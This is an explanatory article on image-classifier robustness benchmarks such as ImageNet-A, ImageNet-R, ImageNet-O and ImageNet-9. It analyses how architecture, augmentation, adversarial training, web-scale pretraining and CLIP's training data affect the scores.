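Network design made a larger difference on ImageNet-A than altering the training images. ResNeXt-50, which splits its filters into groups, scored 4.8%. Res2Net-50, which has about as many layers as ResNet-50 but processes features at several scales within each block, scored 14.6%. That is more than ResNet-50 gained from ten times as much labelled data. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that better designs are a promising way to make classifiers more robust. Processing several scales might especially help with ImageNet-A's small objects, though the paper doesn't test this.

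The effect of a model's design is easy to confuse with the effect of its training. DeiT-small, a vision Transformer with about as many parameters as Res2Net-50, scored 19.1%, but its training included Mixup, which on its own had added about four points to a ResNet-50's score. That is roughly DeiT-small's lead over Res2Net-50, so the Transformer design may not explain the lead.

The self-attention components help on ImageNet-A but not on ImageNet-R. The table shows what happened when Hendrycks and colleagues added SE to larger networks.

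| | Clean error (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 7.1 | 60.7 |
| ResNet-101 with SE | 6.7 | 61.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 |
| ResNet-152 with SE | 6.6 | 60.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 6.8 | 58.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) with SE | 5.9 | 59.6 |

All three networks got better at photographs and slightly worse at renditions. But on ImageNet-A, SE raised ResNet-101's accuracy from 4.7% to 8.6% and ResNet-152's from 6.1% to 9.4%. It isn't obvious why. If SE made a network rely more on the background, we would expect it to lower accuracy on ImageNet-A, where backgrounds are often misleading.

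### More data and unknown objects

ImageNet-21K pretraining also raised the ResNet-50's AUPR on ImageNet-O by 5.7 points, one of the larger gains in the paper. But ImageNet-O's images also come from the full ImageNet, so part of the gain could be due to the model having learned their classes during pretraining. The paper's results can't show how much.

Hendrycks and colleagues also pretrained a ResNet-50 on Places365, a large collection of scene photographs. Earlier research had found that networks trained on Places365 develop different features from those trained on ImageNet, so they might also make different mistakes. After further training on ImageNet-1K, the network scored 14.9% on ImageNet-O and 1.6% on ImageNet-A, both lower than without Places365. Extra photographs alone aren't enough to raise the scores, but this is a poor check on the ImageNet-21K result because Places365 has labels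 for scenes, not objects.

As for altering the training images, the paper says only that it hardly helps on ImageNet-O and gives no figures.

### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training raised an ordinary ResNet-50's error by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and by 17.2 points on clean images. The difference between the two errors fell from 56.0 points to 43.5, which looks like the best result in the table, only because clean error rose more than ImageNet-R error.

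Adversarial training does seem to preserve something useful for renditions. It reduced the network's odds of labelling an ordinary photograph correctly from 11.7 to 3.0. If the odds on ImageNet-R had fallen in the same proportion, the network would get only about 13% of the renditions right, but it gets 31.4%. The ordinary ResNet-50 is still the better choice for labelling renditions, because it gets 36.1% right.

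Xiao and colleagues report that adversarial training didn't help with backgrounds, though again they give no figures in the text. This is unsurprising, because adversarial training makes only tiny changes to the pixels. A bird in the training set still appears against the sky, so the sky is still a good clue that the image shows a bird.

### Training on random backgrounds

In Mixed-Rand, each object has a background from a random class, so a model trained on it can't learn to use the background to predict the object's class. The table gives accuracy for three ResNet-50s that Xiao and colleagues trained on different versions of ImageNet-9.

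| Accuracy (%) | Trained on originals | Trained on Mixed-Same | Trained on Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 86.0 | 75.0 | 73.2 |
| Mixed-Same | 73.8 | 74.4 | 71.3 |
| Mixed-Rand | 53.6 | 51.4 | 71.5 |
| BG-gap (points) | 20.2 | 23.0 | −0.2 |

Unlike adversarial training, this closes the gap mainly by improving the weaker score. Accuracy on Mixed-Rand rises by 18 points, while accuracy on Mixed-Same falls by only 2.5. The remaining gap of −0.2 points is about eight of the 4,050 pictures.

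The method lowers accuracy on the original photographs by 12.7 points. Most of this loss seems to come from training on pasted pictures with rough edges and repeated strips, because the network trained on Mixed-Same lost 10.9 points even though its backgrounds came from the correct class and it could still learn from them. The missing link between backgrounds and classes would then explain only about 1.8 points. This may underestimate the value of a real background, since Mixed-Same also breaks narrower links between objects and scenes. Still, cleaner cut-outs might greatly reduce the loss.

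Removing backgrounds from the training images works less well. A ResNet-50 trained on objects against plain black had a BG-gap of 11.8 points, even though it couldn't have learned which scenes go with which objects from those images. Some of this gap may come from colours or textures that an object shares with its usual surroundings. Training also never required the network to ignore a background, and the network classified only 35.9% of Mixed-Rand images correctly.

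None of these networks has a score on the other three test sets. They can output only nine broad classes, so they can't sort images into ImageNet-A's 200 classes.

### Do the scores rise and fall together?

*Natural Adversarial Examples* lists scores on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O for 27 models. A rank correlation shows whether the models come in the same order on both. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, it is approximately

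$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 160}{27 \times 728} \approx 0.95$$

A value of 1 would mean exactly the same order. One of the 27 is the doubtful network with rotation prediction, but leaving it out doesn't change the result.

The correlation between recognising difficult photographs in ImageNet-A and noticing unknown objects in ImageNet-O could have at least two causes other than a shared ability. The models range from AlexNet to a modern vision Transformer, and a better model may do better on both test sets. The images in both were also selected with the help of a ResNet-50, so a model that makes the same mistakes as a ResNet-50 will do badly on both.

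Suppose that a model has a general quality $q$ and a similarity $s$ to ResNet-50, that these vary independently, and that its scores are $\alpha q - \beta s$ on ImageNet-A and $\gamma q - \delta s$ on ImageNet-O, with all four constants positive. The covariance of the two scores is then

$$\alpha\gamma\,\text{Var}(q) + \beta\delta\,\text{Var}(s)$$

Both terms are positive, so either one alone could produce the correlation. General quality may well be enough to do so. Vaze and colleagues found correlations of 0.99 or higher between accuracy and detection within the ResNet family, using unknown classes chosen without using a ResNet-50.

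Model rankings on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R agree much less. *The Many Faces of Robustness* gives results on both for 13 models, and the rank correlation of their accuracies is 0.51. For the eight that are versions of ResNet-50, it is 0.26, which is too weak to mean much with so few models. These figures can't be compared fairly with the 0.95, because most of the 27 models differ in design, while the eight ResNet-50s differ mainly in training. Comparing designs that range from weak to strong tends to raise the correlation between any two test sets. Comparing versions of a single network is a better way to find out whether a particular change helps on both.

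*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) looked at models that learn from unlabelled images. Their accuracy on the standard validation set had a correlation of 0.99 with their accuracy on ImageNetV2, the close copy of that set. The correlation was only about 0.6 with the sets of renditions, sketches and adversarially selected photographs. The bend at ResNet-50's accuracy could partly explain the lower correlation for the adversarially selected photographs, since this kind of correlation measures how close the points are to a straight line, not just whether the models keep the same order.

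### Do gains on artificial changes carry over?

ImageNet-C is a popular test set made by applying 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to the ImageNet validation images at five strengths. Altering existing photographs is much easier than collecting thousands of new ones, but researchers disagree about whether progress on such tests carries over to unaltered pictures.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues argue that resistance to artificial corruptions mostly doesn't carry over to natural changes in the test images. They compared models' resistance to these corruptions with their effective robustness, which is accuracy on a natural test set beyond what clean accuracy predicts. The correlation between the two was 0.24 for ImageNetV2 and about zero for both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, a set of photographs with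 unusual poses, backgrounds and viewpoints. It was higher for two sets of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52.

Even a good correlation wouldn't show that training on corruptions helps. One model in the study was trained on pictures with altered colour saturation. It lost only 1% of its accuracy when the saturation of test images changed, compared with 12% for an ordinary model. But between neighbouring video frames it still lost 18%, and the ordinary model lost 19%. Training on one corruption often didn't help with others either.

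Hendrycks and colleagues were responding to an earlier version of this paper, which covered ImageNetV2 and video frames but not ImageNet-R. Their main counterexample is DeepAugment combined with AugMix. The combination greatly reduced a ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-C, though neither method uses that test set's corruptions, and reduced its error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points.

"The Many Faces of Robustness" also tested networks on 1,000 blurry photographs collected from Flickr. The ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 58.7% of them, and the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix misclassified 51.7%. Every method that helped with artificial corruptions also helped with these photographs, while adversarial training made the network worse at both artificial and real blur.

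Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their own study, and the results largely agree. They found an effective robustness of 10.2 points for the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix. This is close to the 10.7-point improvement that Hendrycks and colleagues had measured, as we would expect when clean accuracy hardly changes. A ResNeXt-101 with the same training had an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

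Among models without extra training data, an adversarially trained model with extra components that remove noise from its features had the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-R, at 22.7 points. Its accuracy on the renditions was also 5.7 points higher than that of the model it was based on, whereas the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had become less accurate on them. The two networks differ in more than one way, and Taori and colleagues leave open how and why adversarial training helps with renditions.

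Across all the models they tested that had extra data or a robustness method, resistance to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.35 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. But the correlation was 0.76 among models that used a method other than adversarial training or extra data. Both groups therefore find that gains on artificial corruptions carry over to ImageNet-R for methods such as DeepAugment. They also agree that ImageNet-21K pretraining helps little on ImageNet-R.

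Hendrycks and colleagues go too far when they call their results "a resounding validation" of artificial tests, because some of their own experiments point the other way. They trained networks to recognise types of business from photographs of North American storefronts and tested them on French ones. The ordinary ResNet-50 got 56.7% of the French photographs wrong, and DeepAugment raised this to 59.1%. AugMix lowered it to 55.4%, but it also improved results on North American storefronts by about half as much. Taori and colleagues likewise found that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

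How much an improvement carries over depends on which real shifts a study includes. The artificial changes worked best where they resembled the real ones. Results on artificially blurred images predicted results on real blurry photographs, and training on distorted textures helped with renditions. Nothing in DeepAugment resembles French architecture, a small object or an unusual camera angle. A study with more test sets like ImageNet-R and fewer like ObjectNet would have found more carry-over.

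Hendrycks and colleagues recommend testing any new method on several distribution shifts. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tries to steer vision Transformers away from spurious cues, does this with ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and SI-Score, an artificial set that varies an object's position, size and rotation.

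## What the scores mean for models trained on web-scale data

Pretraining on the full ImageNet hardly reduced a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R, probably because ImageNet's collectors tried to exclude drawings and toys. Instagram has plenty of both, and a network pretrained on Instagram pictures did far better.

### A billion Instagram pictures

Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 that was first trained to predict the hashtags of about a billion Instagram pictures, then trained on ImageNet-1K. The table compares it with two versions of the same network trained without the Instagram pictures. Clean error covers only ImageNet-R's 200 classes.

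| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | Clean error (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K only | 6.2 | 57.5 | 10.2 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 6.1 | 47.9 | 11.5 |
| Pretrained on Instagram | 4.1 | 24.2 | 45.4 |

Instagram pretraining cut the error rate on ImageNet-R by 33.3 percentage points, eliminating 58% of the errors. (The paper's text gives the improvement as 37.5%, which matches neither figure.) On artificial corruptions, the paper's new augmentation method beats models pretrained on 1,000 times as much labelled data, but on ImageNet-R the Instagram model makes half as many errors as the augmented one. The paper's abstract includes the claim that augmentation beats pretraining but doesn't limit it to artificial corruptions.

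Hendrycks and colleagues were cautious about this result because, without seeing the Instagram pictures, they couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this model. They had no reason to think that anyone had removed artwork from the pictures, and a network that has seen thousands of cartoon lions with the hashtag "lion" doesn't need to generalise from photographs to cartoons.

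Drawings in the training data can't explain the gain on ImageNet-A, which consists almost entirely of photographs. Part of the gain may arise because ImageNet-A accuracy climbs more steeply once clean accuracy passes ResNet-50's, with each extra point of clean accuracy going with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. If the network's clean accuracy on ImageNet-A's classes also rose by about 2.1 points, the expected gain from that alone would be about 17 points, roughly half of the 35 observed.

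### How CLIP classifies a picture

The Instagram model still finished its training on ImageNet's labels, but CLIP can work without them. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million internet pictures and their accompanying text in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a piece of text. The networks are trained to match each picture with its text, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training adjusts them so that the embeddings of a true pair point in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs don't.

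To classify a picture, the tester writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a lynx." CLIP then compares the picture's embedding $u$ with the embedding $v_i$ of each text and turns the results into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s \cos(u, v_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s \cos(u, v_j)}}$$

The cosine measures how closely the two directions align. CLIP learns the scale $s$ during training, up to a maximum of 100. Suppose $s$ is 100 and a picture has a cosine of 0.30 with the text for "lynx" and 0.27 with the text for "Persian cat". If those are the only two classes, "lynx" gets a probability of about 95%, since $e^{3}$ is about 20. Small differences between cosines can therefore produce very confident answers.

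Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on the labelled examples of the test's classes. The wording of the texts affects accuracy. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. Writing "A photo of a…" before the class name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 phrasings added another 3.5.

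### CLIP's scores

The best CLIP model of 2021 got 76.2% on the standard ImageNet validation set, about the same as the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. Radford and colleagues also tested it on seven sets of unaltered pictures, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. A ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ordinary ImageNet images. CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these sets by up to 75%.

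Even a small CLIP model does well. The next table compares two ResNets with two CLIP models of the same size, called ViT-B/32. OpenAI trained one of these on its own 400 million pictures. The other is an open-source copy trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of web pictures with captions. Its scores come from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*

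| Accuracy (%) | Standard validation set | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 36.1 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 39.3 | 4.7 |
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 63.4 | 69.2 | 31.4 |
| CLIP, LAION-400M | 62.9 | 73.5 | 21.6 |

Both CLIP models score about 13 points lower than the ResNet-50 on the standard validation set but more than 30 points higher on ImageNet-R. They score higher on ImageNet-R than on the validation set, but only because the validation score covers all 1,000 classes and ImageNet-R has 200.

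CLIP's lead on ImageNet-A comes partly from the filter, which lowers scores most for networks that share ResNet-50's mistakes, as networks trained on ImageNet tend to. CLIP learned from other pictures and presumably shares fewer of those mistakes, so the filter will have left in more pictures that are easy for CLIP. The gap between 31.4% and 2.2% therefore probably overstates how much better CLIP is at difficult photographs in general.

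The two CLIP models have almost the same accuracy on the standard validation set, but the LAION model scores 4 points higher on ImageNet-R and 10 points lower on ImageNet-A. The models differ mainly in their training data, so the choice of web images seems to affect which of the two test sets a model does well on.

CLIP's advantage also seems limited to certain kinds of change. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models were more robust than standard ImageNet models on natural distribution shifts, but generally not on the other kinds of test in its benchmark.

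### Captions or pictures?

CLIP differs from a ResNet trained on ImageNet in many ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) investigates which of these differences accounts for CLIP's effective robustness. It considers the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the training objective of matching images with captions.

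Testing the effect of captions requires pictures with both captions and class labels. Many of ImageNet's photographs come from Flickr, and their original titles, descriptions and tags were recovered for 463,622 of the training images. This text included the name of the class in 94% of cases. One ResNet-50 was then trained on the captions using CLIP's method, and another was trained in the ordinary way on the labels of the same photographs.

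Training on captions instead of labels didn't improve effective robustness on most of the shifted test sets. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with CLIP's text network, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

These classifiers were weak. The one trained on complete captions got 31.5% on the standard validation set, 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 3.0% on ImageNet-A. Accuracy on ImageNet-A was so low that the experiment can't show much about that test set. Fang and colleagues also leave it out of some of their comparisons because of the bend.

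A second experiment used different pictures and almost no language. YFCC-15M is a collection of nearly 15 million Flickr pictures with English titles or descriptions, and CLIP models trained on it have effective robustness. Fang and colleagues started with a vision Transformer trained on these pictures without text, then trained it to classify the 11% of pictures whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label.

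| Trained on YFCC-15M | Standard validation set (%) | Average on shifted test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Pictures first, then class names | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The second model had about as much effective robustness as CLIP. Its labels came from text, but it had no network for processing language. Captions may therefore matter mostly because they allow training on a huge variety of pictures that nobody has labelled by hand.

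The evidence is also against the other explanations, dataset size and training objective. Training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so size alone can't be the cause. Networks trained on ImageNet to match altered copies of the same picture, an objective similar to CLIP's, had little or no effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found none in CLIP models trained only on ImageNet's photographs and their captions.

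Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the distribution of its training images. It is still unclear which properties of those images help. Web images show objects in more places and from more angles than ImageNet does, which might help a network recognise them more generally. Web images also include drawings, and possibly the test images themselves.

### Removing near copies of the test images

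LAION-400M contains some of the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on drawings that resembled something in its training data. It classified 35% of the drawings least similar to that data correctly, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

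The researchers then removed the pictures that gave LAION this advantage. They measured the similarity of two pictures by the cosine between their CLIP embeddings. For each test picture $t$, they found its closest match among ImageNet's training images:

$$m(t) = \max_{x \in \text{ImageNet}} \cos(\phi(t), \phi(x))$$

Here $\phi$ is the embedding. They deleted every LAION picture whose similarity to $t$ was greater than $m(t)$. For example, if the test picture is a drawing of a husky and its closest match in ImageNet is a photograph of a husky in snow, they deleted every LAION picture that resembled the drawing more than that photograph did.

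The starting dataset combined ImageNet's training images with the 200 million LAION images left after duplicates were removed. A new CLIP ViT-B/32 was trained for each row of the table.

| Near matches removed for | Pictures removed | Standard validation set (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 72.9 | 23.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 69.5 | 23.4 |
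| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 68.9 | 72.4 | 23.0 |
| Six test sets together | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 |

Removing near matches of ImageNet-R images from the training data lowered accuracy on that test set by only 3.4 points. Doing the same for ImageNet-A lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, or about 26 of the 7,500 photographs. For ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, but an ImageNet-trained model with the same clean accuracy would get only about 14%. Near matches therefore explain a small part of CLIP's lead.

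### Removing the drawings altogether

The training data no longer includes the closest matches to the husky drawing, but it still includes drawings of wolves, poodles and lighthouses. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledged this and left open whether a model could learn what drawings look like from drawings of other subjects, learn what huskies look like from photographs, and combine the two.

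In their later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried to remove every rendition from the training data. They used the strict classifiers from their audit of ImageNet-R to select about 57 million natural images from the same 200 million LAION pictures, and trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on those alone. They compared this model with one trained on 57 million random LAION pictures. By their estimate, 8% to 14% of these were renditions. They trained a third model on the natural images with 13 million of them replaced by renditions.

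| Training pictures (57 million each) | Average on five sets of photographs (%) | Average on seven sets of renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| Natural images and 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| Random | 37.6 | 40.7 |

Without renditions in its training data, the model lost almost half of its accuracy on rendition sets, which include ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and hardly any on photograph sets, which include ImageNet-A and the standard validation set. The loss on renditions was larger on versions of the test sets without misplaced images, where accuracy fell from 39.6% to 17.8%. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million, so the researchers expect it to hold for larger training sets too.

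The two experiments removed different things, so this result may not contradict the earlier one, although the researchers say it does. The earlier experiment removed near matches for all six test sets. When the researchers applied their new classifiers to the pictures that remained, they found that at least 6.4% were renditions. That is about 12 million pictures, compared with nearly 16 million before the removal, so roughly three quarters of the clear renditions remained.

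Both results make sense if a model needs to see many drawings, but not necessarily of the same objects. Another of the later experiments supports this, because models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition sets. We would expect this if models learned about the objects from photographs and about the style from a modest number of drawings.

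The comparison is imperfect because the strict classifiers also discarded many ambiguous pictures, and the researchers didn't check whether the natural images and the renditions showed the same kinds of object. A shortage of some classes could explain part of the loss on renditions, but probably not much of it, because accuracy on photographs of largely the same classes barely changed.

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R to measure whether a model that had seen only photographs could recognise a cartoon. LAION contains many drawings, so a high score for a model trained on it mostly shows that the model can recognise drawings after seeing many of them. This is still useful to anyone who wants to label cartoons.

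On unaltered photographs such as those in ImageNet-A, however, the model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as models trained on all kinds of LAION pictures. Neither drawings nor near copies in the training data explain its advantage on ImageNet-A. Greater variety among the training photographs seems the most likely cause, though neither study tested this directly.

### When ImageNet accuracy is a poor baseline

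Effective robustness can be misleading when models were trained on different data, because its baseline comes from ImageNet-trained models, which have an advantage on the standard validation set. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found near duplicates of 2.67% of the validation images in ImageNet's training set, but of only 0.14% in LAION-400M. The validation images also resemble ImageNet's training images more generally, but differ in distribution from CLIP's training data, so CLIP's validation score understates how well it classifies images like those it was trained on. This lower score makes CLIP's scores on other tests look surprisingly high.

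Their experiments show how much this matters. When they added ImageNet's training images to the 200 million LAION pictures, CLIP's scores changed as follows.

| | Standard validation set (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION only | 62.1 | 72.6 | 21.7 |
| LAION and ImageNet | 68.7 | 72.9 | 23.3 |

The second model is better on all three, but its effective robustness on ImageNet-R is lower. A standard model with 68.7% clean accuracy would do noticeably better on ImageNet-R than one with 62.1%, so the baseline rises by more than the 0.3 points CLIP gains.

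The same effect makes one of Radford and colleagues' findings look worse than it is. When they fitted a new final layer to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on the standard validation set rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but most of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared. This was mainly because the baseline had risen, since average accuracy on the seven shifted test sets fell only slightly. Some of the loss was real, as accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 1.9 on ImageNet-A.

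Making a classifier worse can also raise its effective robustness. Suppose a standard model gets 76% on the validation set and 36% on drawings. If we replace half of its answers with random guesses, it gets about 38% and 18%. If the shift to drawings divides every standard model's odds of being right by the same factor, a standard model that gets 38% on the validation set would get only about 10% on drawings. The model with random guesses would therefore have an effective robustness of about 8 points.

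Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred experiments on CLIP's text prompts, varying the phrasing and the class names and even surrounding the names with random words. Some versions had higher effective robustness, but only because they were less accurate. Mixing random answers into the predictions had the same effect.

The accuracies themselves are a safer guide than the size of CLIP's effective robustness, which depends on treating ImageNet's photographs as the normal case. CLIP labels far more renditions correctly than a ResNet-50 does, whatever baseline one chooses.

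### What is an unknown class for CLIP?

Whether ImageNet-O's images are out-of-distribution also depends on the training data. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K has no label for Tyrannosaurus rex, but CLIP's training data probably includes pictures of the dinosaur paired with its name.

Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's training data by searching for pictures whose accompanying text contained any of 500,000 words and phrases. They started with words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, then added common word pairs, the titles of popular articles, and every WordNet concept not yet on the list. ImageNet-O's classes come from WordNet, so the researchers searched for all their names and kept up to 20,000 pictures for each search. Some searches may have found few pictures, but in general we can't assume that CLIP wasn't trained on these classes.

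For CLIP, "unknown" means only that the tester left the right name off the list. ImageNet-O therefore measures whether CLIP is less confident when the correct answer is missing. This can matter in practice, because a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of folders may also receive pictures that belong in none of them. ImageNet-O doesn't measure how CLIP would respond to an object it had never seen.

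This also explains why current methods for detecting unknown objects with models trained on web-scale data work so much better when given additional class names. Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the names of ImageNet-O's own classes, which turned detecting unknown objects into ordinary classification.

### Does CLIP depend on backgrounds?

Radford and colleagues argue that a zero-shot model shouldn't be able to exploit patterns found only in ImageNet, because it hasn't trained on ImageNet. But they add in a footnote that it can still exploit patterns that its training data shares with the test set. Backgrounds are probably one such pattern. Cows often stand on grass in web photos too, so training on web data removes this spurious cue only if the data includes enough cows in other places, such as beaches.

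Captions might encourage a model to pay attention to the background. Fang and colleagues recovered the Flickr text for ImageNet photographs, including one labelled "drake". Its title is "Reflected Duck", and its tags include "lake", "water" and "bird". Noticing the lake as well as the duck helps a model pick out this text from thousands of others. A model trained this way could learn to distinguish the two, since lakes also appear in captions without ducks. But it could also learn that a picture of a lake is a fairly good match for the word "duck".

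The evidence from tests is limited. In Bersch and colleagues' study, the CLIP model, like all the others, became less accurate as the background grew more distant from the object's class. But when Taesiri and colleagues zoomed in on the centre of ImageNet-A's photographs, it helped ImageNet-trained networks and not CLIP. Surroundings and small objects may therefore affect CLIP less, but this evidence is weak because zooming also cuts off parts of some objects.

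ImageNet-9 could measure CLIP's BG-gap, but the result would depend on the text used to describe each class. "Instrument" could refer to a violin or a scalpel, and "carnivore" ordinarily includes dogs, which ImageNet-9 puts in a separate class. A tester could avoid this ambiguity by giving CLIP the names of all 370 original classes and merging its answers into the nine groups. But CLIP would then be choosing from a longer list than a network trained on the nine classes, so their scores wouldn't be directly comparable.

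### How much room is left?

ImageNet-A has become much easier for the best models since CLIP. The best classifier in Guo's study scored 91.5%, disagreeing with the label on only 51 of 600 pictures, and some of those labels must be wrong.

The number of real mistakes depends on which estimate of the label errors one uses. The two AI models in Guo's study rejected 4.0% of labels, and at that rate 24 of the 600 labels are wrong. If the classifier disagreed with all 24, it made 27 real mistakes, or 4.5%. On the same assumption, Volkov and colleagues' estimate of 5.8% would mean about 35 wrong labels and 16 real mistakes. The human volunteer's 10% would mean about 60 wrong labels, more than the classifier's 51 disagreements with the labels. The classifier would then have to agree with some of the wrong labels, and a higher score could be a bad sign.

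The sample adds about two points of uncertainty in either direction. ImageNet-A can therefore still distinguish a model that scores 60% from one that scores 90%, but a difference between 92% and 94% may reflect which wrong labels the models' predictions happen to match.

The highest possible score on ImageNet-R is harder to estimate. The audit examined the style of its images, and a natural photograph of a lion is still correctly labeled "lion", so removing such photographs wouldn't necessarily change that score. Some of the last remaining errors will probably involve the 31 dog breeds, which even people may not be able to tell apart in a cartoon.
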